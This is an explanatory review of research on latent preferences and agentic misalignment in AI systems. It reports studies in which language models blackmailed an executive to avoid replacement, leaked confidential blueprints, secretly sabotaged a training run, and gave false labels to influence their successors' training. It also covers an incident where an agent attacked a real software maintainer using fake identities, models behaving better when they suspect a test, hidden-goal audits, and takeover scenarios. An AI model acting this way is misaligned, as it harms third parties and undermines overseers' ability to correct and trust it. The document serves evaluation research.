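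A policy with a fixed list of outputs can't act on a latent preference about an action that isn't on the list. If engineers add the action and retrain the policy, its behaviour will depend largely on the new training, which they can observe. But a fixed list prevents new options only while the environment stays the same. The CoinRun agent gained an option when the wall stopped blocking its way, even though its set of buttons was fixed.

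The worry applies directly to planners and to policies that score actions by their descriptions, because both can rank actions they have never taken. With a planner, developers can at least examine the reward estimate. With a policy that scores descriptions, the ranking of an unusual action may depend on a weight that training never tested, as in the example with a starting value of 0.3 or −0.3.

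A language model that mostly repeats familiar routines may ignore a new tool, or misuse it through incompetence. One that reads tool descriptions and looks for the quickest route to a result is much more like a policy that scores actions by their descriptions, and Lv and colleagues' comparison suggests that reinforcement learning makes models behave more this way. The comparison involved one small model and one narrow kind of task, but developers now use reinforcement learning widely to train agents. These experiments don't show what such a model would do with a tool that served some goal of its own, because all the tools were for the assigned task, unlike the options in simulations where models can resort to blackmail or sabotage.

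## Tests that give language-model agents harmful options

Researchers can safely offer a model a harmful option by simulating it, so that the test presents the option as real but its consequences never occur. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first large study of this kind, covering 16 models from several developers.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a company's email and could send messages without approval. From the emails, Alex learned that a new executive was having an affair and planned to replace Alex with another system that afternoon, but nobody suggested blackmail. In the main version, Alex's instructions also gave it the goal of serving American interests, while the company was moving towards a more global outlook that the replacement would share.

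In a second scenario, Alex had access to a military contractor's confidential blueprints, and a supposed competitor that shared Alex's assigned goal asked for them. The emails made clear that Alex would keep its job whatever it did. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model. The results for six of the models follow.

| Model | Blackmail, with assigned goal and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with assigned goal only |
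|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Anthropic also ran a version without the threat or the conflict over goals. No model blackmailed anyone in it, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked information, in one run out of 100. So knowing about the affair wasn't enough to make the models use it.

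The scenario could still have led models towards blackmail once they had a motive. Anthropic compares the affair to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act has to go off later. The scenario also ruled out harmless alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, the board was out of reach, and any replacement for the executive would hold the same views. Models generally preferred ethical options when these were available. The rates therefore measure how often models chose blackmail when the alternative was failure. A version in which Alex could appeal to somebody would show how many models resort to blackmail only when they have no harmless alternative.

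Obedience to an assigned goal explains the blackmail much better for some models than for others. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in 80 per cent of runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when it didn't. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs without an assigned goal, even though the emails said that its replacement had the same priorities and worked better. Anthropic suspects several causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what was good for the company, and distrust of what the emails said.

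When Opus 4 had an assigned goal, the content of that goal mattered less than one might expect. Anthropic tried eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and Opus 4 leaked blueprints with every one. It did so in 57 per cent of runs when its goal was to serve American interests and in 60 per cent when it was to share benefits globally. A model with strong views on that question should have leaked much more for one side than for the other. But the rate fell to 2 per cent when the goal was to put ethical principles first.

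Obeying an assigned goal can still be dangerous. If a model would betray its employer whenever an assigned goal required it, nobody could have observed this while the model only answered questions in a chat window. The model would have a latent preference for achieving the goal over keeping a confidence, whereas Collector wanted the servers for itself. The models also did not always follow instructions. Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37 per cent of runs, down from 96 per cent, after Anthropic added an instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage.

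Role-play is harder to rule out. Language models are trained on many stories in which a threatened machine turns on its makers, and Alex's situation is much like the start of one. Blackmail would harm the executive just as much if the model were role-playing. But a model that was continuing a familiar story might behave quite differently in a setting with the same stakes and less drama, so it would be useful to test one. The blueprint scenario partly does this, since it has no affair and no threat to Alex, and most models still leaked the blueprints in a substantial share of runs.

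Anthropic also built a scenario that it calls extremely contrived, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Five of the ten models in the results cancelled the alert in more than 80 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did, although it used blackmail in most runs of the main scenario.

### Smaller models and permissive instructions

Seven smaller models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, were tested in the blackmail scenario in April 2026. Most behaved much better. Qwen 2.5 72B blackmailed the executive in 4 per cent of runs and Llama 3.1 70B in 3 per cent, and three other models never did. Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 8B had the highest rates, and small changes to their instructions had large effects.

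| Model | With safety instructions | Original instructions | With permissive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 28% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8% | 18% | 68% |

The three lines of permissive instructions told the model to use all the information it had, including personal information, and said that every strategy was acceptable. This permission may have released a preference that the models already had, but a model with no interest in its own survival might also use the affair if it read those lines as an order. One could test this by giving the same permission to a model that faced no threat and had no conflict with the company. If that model still used the affair, it would probably be following the instruction.

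The models' written reasoning helps to interpret the low scores. With the original instructions, Ministral mentioned using the affair as leverage in 99 of 100 runs but acted on the idea in only 18, so it usually noticed the option and declined it. Microsoft's Phi-4 mentioned leverage in 56 per cent of runs under the permissive instructions and blackmailed the executive once, which is good evidence of restraint. Llama 3 8B never used blackmail, but this may reflect a lack of skill, because it rarely mentioned the possibility and its output was incoherent under the permissive instructions.

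### Sabotage, fraud and leaks in newer models

By 2026, Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for new failures in newer models from six developers. In three of their scenarios, an AI auditor played the people around the model, and each model went through each scenario 20 times.

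One scenario put the model in charge of experiments at an AI company. The project leader had ordered a training run that would weaken another AI system's ability to report on its own internal states. According to messages in the scenario, the model had already objected twice and the leader had overruled it. Twelve models faced this scenario, and the results for eight are below.

| Model | Interfered secretly (of 20 runs) | Interfered openly (of 20 runs) |
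|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 2 |

Models interfered openly in 88 of the 240 runs and secretly in 12. When they interfered openly, they blocked or altered the run without permission but told the team, so the people in charge could have reversed the decision. In the secret cases, they presented the run as normal.

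The invented history makes these results harder to interpret. A model that reads about its own earlier objections may keep playing the character who made them. Running the scenario without that history would show how much the history matters. Another useful comparison would be an equally controversial order unrelated to the treatment of AI systems.

Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the rates as a ranking. They searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might have equally serious failures in scenarios that nobody has written yet. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out occasional sabotage.

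Souly, Kirk and colleagues had looked for the same kind of behaviour earlier, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and confirmed no cases of research sabotage, though two Claude models frequently refused to take part in some of the work.

In the second scenario from Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing company asks the model to tidy up the company's files in a way that hides a payment to himself. The scenario mostly measures obedience, since a model can comply without having any goals of its own. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

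Sonnet 4.6 often stopped an experiment that it objected to but never helped to hide the payment, while Grok 4.3 seldom interfered with the experiment and nearly always altered the records. Across both scenarios, Sonnet appeared to act on ethical views and Grok appeared to do as it was told. A single score for misconduct would not show this difference, and a company would need different precautions for each model.

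In the third scenario, the model had reason to think that its employer had published a false safety claim. Models sent confidential material to outsiders in 9 of 260 runs, and 6 of the 13 models never did. The auditor's characters never suggested leaking anything, which makes the leaks harder to attribute to prompting.

### Changing only the consequence

Lynch and colleagues also ran a simpler test, which provides the clearest evidence of a preference. They asked models to label 18 transcripts according to whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its instructions. In every transcript, Sonnet refused an instruction because it objected either to causing distress in AI systems or to mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

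The researchers varied the prompt's description of how the developer would use the labels. When the correct label would help train future models out of refusing, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 per cent of the time. That fell to 27.8 per cent when the prompt left out the consequence, and to 16.7 per cent when the correct label would help preserve refusals. For Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the consequence reduced the error rate from 74.4 to 3.3 per cent.

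The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in every version. A model that cared only about its assigned task would have given the same labels each time, and ordinary confusion would not depend so much on what the developer planned to do next. The models' choices must therefore have depended on the stated effect on future training. This preference about influence would not appear in ordinary labelling work if the labels had no effect that the model objected to. The models might still have been playing a character that values such refusals, but that makes little difference for predicting their labels.

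The researchers then let the models decline to give a label. Most of the wrong answers disappeared, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 16.7 per cent. When the consequence was reversed, no Claude model gave the wrong label more than 3.3 per cent of the time. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced wrong answers, though Mythos Preview then usually avoided giving a valid label.

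Models from other developers made far fewer errors in the version where the correct label would discourage refusals. GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 per cent. But the researchers chose subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other models might distort their labels to protect something else, and testing this would require different transcripts.

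Many people would share the Claude models' objection to mass surveillance. The models' behavior is still a problem for a developer because they gave false answers to influence how it trained their successors, even though they could have objected openly.

### An attack on real people

In July 2026, some models had real harmful options during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. UK AISI asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyberattacks.

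According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt failed, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

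Nobody had designed this temptation, so the behaviour is harder to attribute to a leading scenario than the blackmail was. It is also an unusually clear example of access creating unintended options, since UK AISI had provided internet access for downloading tools. Earlier testing had given little warning, and before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

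UK AISI concluded that the agents acted to complete their assigned task. In some runs, faulty instructions implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped when they had everything they needed. The instructions did not forbid using the internet in this way or deceiving people. These results suggest that Mythos 5 put finishing a task ahead of a stranger's interests, not that it wanted power or resources for itself.

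Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood the situation. In the original run, it had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. The researchers recreated the situation without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

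Once the researchers had added about four statements, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. The additions did not change how often it continued the attack, and with all 16 statements it continued in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

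Mythos 5 thus usually complied with a prohibition, but the fact that an action would hurt someone usually did not stop it. It may have weighed the harm and put the task first, or the harm may have played no part in its decision. When models attacked, between 11 and 57 per cent of their transcripts, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Asking the model about harm partway through the task, and keeping its answer in context as it continued, would help to distinguish these explanations.

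The gap resembles the one between imagined and real electric shocks, but here even a developer who had the model's correct answer would have predicted its behaviour wrongly. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people, while Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

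Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's thinking as "motivated reasoning". For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers also keep one. They found 15 types of bad argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas careless mistakes would have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

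Training a model on explicit rules may not stop it from choosing harmful options. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught a small model a set of rules and then rewarded it for breaking the rule against causing harm. Of its harmful answers, 92 per cent came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for a version that had never learned the rules. Training on the rules also did not reduce harmful actions on Anthropic's 2025 tests.

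### How often other models do the same

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour was. Each challenge stated which targets were allowed, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to a target that wasn't. They also examined the reasons models gave for stopping short of doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
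|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but Opus 5.5 mostly gave the kind of reason that should still apply when an attack becomes easier. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, so its clean record is weak evidence of what it would do with more skill or better access. OpenAI's more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack, and the researchers think that removing practical obstacles may partly explain why.

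The difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is also striking, given how similar they had seemed before release. The true difference may be smaller, because Opus 4.8 wrote such long reasoning that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, which may have prevented further attacks.

### When a model suspects a test

A weakness of all the simulated options is that the model may not believe they are real. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. In the 2025 blackmail study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real. In 500 runs, it concluded it was in a test 64.8 per cent of the time and in a real situation 21.4 per cent of the time. It blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of the runs it judged to be tests and 55.1 per cent of those it judged to be real.

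This comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else about a run could have affected both the judgement and the choice. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment that comes closer to showing cause. When researchers suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents evaluation awareness, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on recognising the test, although interfering with a model's internal activity may have side effects.

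A model may behave better in tests because it is being deceptive, or because training rewarded caution in situations that look like tests and the model learned to be cautious only there. In either case, the test makes the model's behaviour elsewhere look better than it is.

A model that believes its targets are fake may do things it would avoid if it thought real people were involved, as seems to have happened in the July incident. In 89 per cent of the simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 per cent might overstate how often it would attack in real situations. Suspecting a test made little visible difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it raised the possibility of a test and in 4 of the other 8.

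Evaluation awareness also makes it difficult to tell whether models are improving. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the simulated challenges. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less, which may be because they have better values or because they are better at recognising this kind of test. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

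The size of the improvement also depends on the simulation. In UK AISI's challenges, the attack rate fell from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a set of simulations by Anthropic, severely harmful actions fell only from roughly 80 per cent of runs to about 30 per cent. A developer that saw only the first result might have thought the problem was almost solved, although the two tests counted different things.

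Real options avoid some of these difficulties, but a model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Anthropic found four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, when an error had left it connected. OpenAI has reported signs that its models believed they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of real use by its staff. A model that does harm only when it thinks the situation is simulated could therefore still hurt people. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it recognised the simulation.

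Good behaviour in a simulation is harder to interpret. Suppose a model like Collector behaves well whenever it recognises a test and takes the servers whenever it doesn't. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising each test, it has a 12 per cent chance of passing 20 in a row and a less than 0.003 per cent chance of passing 100. But if every test has the same flaw that reveals it as a test, and the model always notices that flaw, the model will pass them all.

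## Whether the worry can be tested

If a model can pass every test and still have a dangerous goal, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the worry. Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, raised this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in November 2025. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems. They don't ask anyone to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as proof.

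Barnett and colleagues also think the available evidence counts against the worry. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers often give these systems new tools, yet people rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behavior. According to Barnett and colleagues, we could say this about anybody. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and we rightly dismiss the second possibility unless we have specific evidence of a plot.

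### How much good behaviour should count

S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no existing model could take over the world or survive without people, so a model that tried would gain nothing. Current models' failure to try is therefore weak evidence of what a more powerful model would do. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay adds that an argument can be sound before there is any data. If a person can work out how an AI system might deceive its trainers, a future system might work it out too. The reader also complains that when researchers produce bad behaviour in an experiment, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial.

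However, defenders of the theory can't dismiss good behaviour as evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail, flattery and cheating on coding tasks by existing models in support of their view. (Barnett and colleagues object that these are human failings, not alien ones.) If bad behaviour makes a hidden goal more likely, its absence must make one less likely, though perhaps only slightly. In the earlier example of asking assistants whether they would take the servers, about 39 independent denials would be needed to cancel out one admission, and a model's answers to the same question are far from independent.

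The cookie example is convincing largely because we know that office workers have had countless opportunities to poison each other and almost never do. We have no comparable record for AI systems that could seize power. The lack of a record makes the worry about AI harder to dismiss than a worry about poisoned cookies, but it isn't evidence that the worry about AI is correct.

### Testing in a box

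A decade earlier, Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* set out the "empirical testing" objection, which holds that developers could keep an AI in a controlled environment that simulates real situations, test it many times, and release it only if it seems safe. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn, and he adds that an AI might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it is.

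Danaher compares this answer to a move in the philosophy of religion. Some critics argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reply that suffering that seems pointless may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. Both replies block an inference from how things seem to how they are.

Danaher thinks Bostrom's answer leads to one of two uncomfortable conclusions. Either the answer is absurd, because it implies that IBM's Watson, the computer that won a television quiz show, might already be a superintelligence biding its time, or we should take such possibilities seriously, in which case Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should stop all AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between them, but argues that the debate needs a better standard for deciding which possibilities matter.

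This dilemma does not apply to the original Collector, because it has no plan to mislead its testers. It would take the servers in a simulation as readily as in real life, so Danaher's proposed tests could expose it. But however many tests were run, they would expose it only if the simulation included servers that Collector could take and believed to be real.

### Claims that a test could refute

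No test can refute the claim that some untried option would expose a bad goal. A single bad result would confirm it, but untried options would remain after any number of good results. The claim also has little practical use, because it gives a developer no reason to withhold one tool rather than another.

A testable claim specifies a system, a kind of option and a prediction. For example, someone might predict that if a particular assistant gains the ability to take idle computing time without asking, it will do so in at least 5 per cent of the jobs that this would speed up. If that were true, the chance of it taking none in 100 such jobs would be at most 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, so that result would be strong evidence against the prediction. The person could then predict a lower rate, or say that the assistant would act only for a larger benefit, but either change would abandon the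 original claim.

People who expect good behaviour should make predictions too. Anthropic's general assessment before release was that Mythos 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8. That assessment did not predict how much more often Mythos 5 would attack forbidden targets in UK AISI's simulated challenges.

### From safe situations to dangerous ones

Some options are too dangerous to offer even as a test. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test an AI only where it couldn't cause a catastrophe, but it has to behave well the first time it could cause one. One danger is that the AI has been faking good behaviour. Carlsmith also considers what might go wrong if it hasn't been faking, which is the case that matters for latent preferences.

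He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob, who has never had the chance to kill him, wouldn't take it. As with the cookies, some of this confidence presumably comes from knowing what people are like. But an AI doesn't have to be safe in every conceivable situation, only in the dangerous ones it actually meets.

Carlsmith then imagines an AI that never meets a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team, during training. It always has a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, and its developers train it not to press the button. They want to know whether it will press the button when it first meets a Dolphins fan. To find out, they can also leave fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of training and see what the AI does when it meets them. If it leaves the button alone each time, and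 isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect Dolphins fans to make a difference.

This is a good test of whether a learned restraint holds with fans that were left out of training. It is less like Collector's case, because the AI always had the button and its developers could train it not to press that button. Collector had never been able to take servers, so it had no trained restraint about taking them. A closer test would leave some buttons out of training as well as some fans.

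Carlsmith also advises developers to keep new options separate from new abilities. He would worry less about giving a very kind person the chance to kill him for his money than about giving them that chance after they had taken a new drug to increase their intelligence. Developers should therefore raise an AI's capability while it has no dangerous options, test the improved version thoroughly, and only then widen its access. This gets harder as AI improves, because a more capable system can find dangerous options in more situations, leaving fewer that are safe enough for testing.

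Carlsmith admits that even careful tests may not reveal how an AI would behave once it had real power. Power might corrupt the AI, or new kinds of reflection might lead it to strange conclusions, and the versions of these changes that developers can safely test might not resemble the dangerous ones closely enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point more forcefully in their book's online supplement. They imagine someone who is considering making a co-worker dictator of the country, and who tests his character by first making him mock dictator of a town. If he abuses his mock power, the townspeople can beat him up or take the job away, whereas a real dictator could order the army to intimidate parliament. His good behaviour in the town is therefore poor evidence of what he would do with the country. A good enough theory of how minds work might allow a prediction, but it couldn't be fully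 tested until he had the army.

The mock dictator has less power than a real one, and even that power is pretend. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of real power, like that of Microsoft, which could not easily take over the world but would be hard to shut down. Developers could observe failures at these levels and correct them, as they did to make language models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Similarly, a co-worker who had been an honest mayor and then an honest governor would be a safer choice than one who had only played at being dictator. But if he would seize the country only when he was sure of success, his years as governor would not reveal it.

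### Adding an option that training left out

Developers could test for latent preferences by leaving a class of options out of training and adding it later, much as Basolo attached swords to platyfish. Suppose they train an assistant that can get computing time only from its users. They then put it in a sealed copy of the company's network and add a tool that can take idle time from other teams. For comparison, they give another copy of the assistant an equally unfamiliar tool that it could misuse without gaining anything. They also train a separate version that has the first tool from the start and is penalized for misusing it.

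The worry would be supported if the assistant used an unfamiliar tool to take far more time than its job required, without permission, while a copy given a different unfamiliar tool used it properly. It would count against the worry if the assistant asked first or left the tool alone as reliably as a version that had practised with it. If both copies misused their tools, that would suggest a general problem with unfamiliar tools rather than a preference for resources.

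Some experiments described earlier come close to this design. The CoinRun agent went through the wall once it became passable, and Lv and colleagues' model adopted a new shortcut as soon as it read about it, but neither option tempted the system to do harm. Lynch and colleagues' labelling experiment did tempt Claude models to do something the developer didn't want, but it didn't give them a new tool.

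A good result for one assistant may not apply to the next one trained in the same way, because random starting values can determine a preference that training leaves open. Developers could repeat the training with different starting values, but they would need to do so many times to be confident. If one training run in four produced an assistant that acted on the unwanted preference, ten runs would still produce only well-behaved assistants about 6 per cent of the time.

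Language models are also difficult to test because they are trained on descriptions of most options before anyone gives them a tool. Even if developers prevent a model from taking computing time, they can't keep everything about that option out of its training. The test would still measure a latent preference, since the model had never had the option, but it would show less about preferences over technologies that no text describes.

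This kind of test also loses value once developers train on it. Carlsmith distinguishes training an AI against a detection method from using the method only to check the finished AI. Both can favour systems that evade detection, but he thinks training is much more likely to do so, and to do it faster. If developers respond to a failed test by adding the missing options to training, they will need a different class of options for the next test.

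### Raising the stakes in steps

Developers could also offer the assistant a series of options that differ only in the size of the prize, such as a minute, an hour, a day and a year of unauthorised computing time. Before each step, they would predict how often the assistant would take the time. If it did so more often as the prize grew, that would support the worry and might give them reason to stop. If it never took the time, that would count against a desire for computing time that grows steadily with the amount on offer. It would not rule out an assistant that acts only for a prize larger than any in the series.

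Extrapolating from small prizes to large ones is risky, because larger sums made people behave worse in the leadership game but better in the wallet experiment. Behaviour can also change abruptly, as Pan and colleagues found with flawed rewards. A wrong prediction in either direction is useful, because it shows that developers don't understand the system well enough to take the next step.

UK AISI's 2026 challenges form a similar series, but with increasing model capability instead of an increasing prize. GPT-5.5's reasons for stopping were a better guide to how its more capable successors behaved than its clean record was, but the researchers pointed this out only after seeing the results. A stronger test would predict the next model's attack rate from its predecessor's reasons before running the challenges.

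### Auditing models with planted goals

Another approach is to plant a hidden goal in a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know what it is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B learned a behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

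The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives the results for six of those sets.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
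| Chat, plus many prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many opening words for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the auditor used the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits of models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when these had also received the stronger training against confessing. It is unclear which of these a model whose goal arose by accident would resemble.

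A clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no goal similar to the planted ones, because the auditor finds those only 58 per cent of the time. Even if the auditor never produced a false positive, a clean audit would favour the absence of such a goal by a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.42, or about 2.4:1. The benchmark doesn't measure false positives, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the auditor always makes ten guesses. A stronger auditor might do considerably better, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

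The planted behaviours were also easier to find than a latent preference would be, because the models could already act on them. The auditor could often identify flattery, for example, just by chatting to the model. To test for latent preferences, researchers could train some models on documents describing how they would take over a company's servers, without giving them access to any. Auditors would then try to pick these models out of a group that included models without this training, before the researchers connected them all to simulated servers. If the auditors succeeded, that would show that people can detect at least some latent preferences in advance. If they did no better than chance, and the models they missed then took over the servers, that would be strong evidence that current audits are inadequate.

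### Predicting choices from a model's activations

Looking inside a model could reveal differences that have never affected its behaviour. In the earlier example, two assistants differed only in an untested weight on computing capacity. Someone who could read that weight would know which assistant was likely to take the servers. A large neural network, however, may not represent such a preference as a single number that someone could read.

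Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for reading or altering activations were less useful than the best prompting tools. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for models trained on demonstrations. The tools fell short partly because the auditor sometimes used them too little, failed to separate real clues from noise, or failed to turn a clue into the right guess.

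Researchers could instead test whether activations predict choices. They would fit a formula relating the model's activations to its choices among options it already has, use it to predict choices among withheld options, and then offer those options in a simulation. Mazeika and colleagues' probes were a step in this direction, but they predicted the model's stated preferences rather than its actions. To be useful, a formula would have to beat a forecast from past choices alone, like the one for BART. If it did so for many unfamiliar kinds of option, developers would have some reason to trust it about one too dangerous to offer. If it worked only for new versions of familiar options, they would know not to rely on it for other kinds.

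The simulation would still have to convince the model. Carlsmith suggests that researchers might eventually be able to change a model's beliefs directly, so that it thought it had a real opportunity to seize power. But he doesn't think developers can count on this. Some dangerous options may depend on technology that nobody has invented, and creating a convincing imitation could be harder for researchers than detecting it would be for a capable AI.
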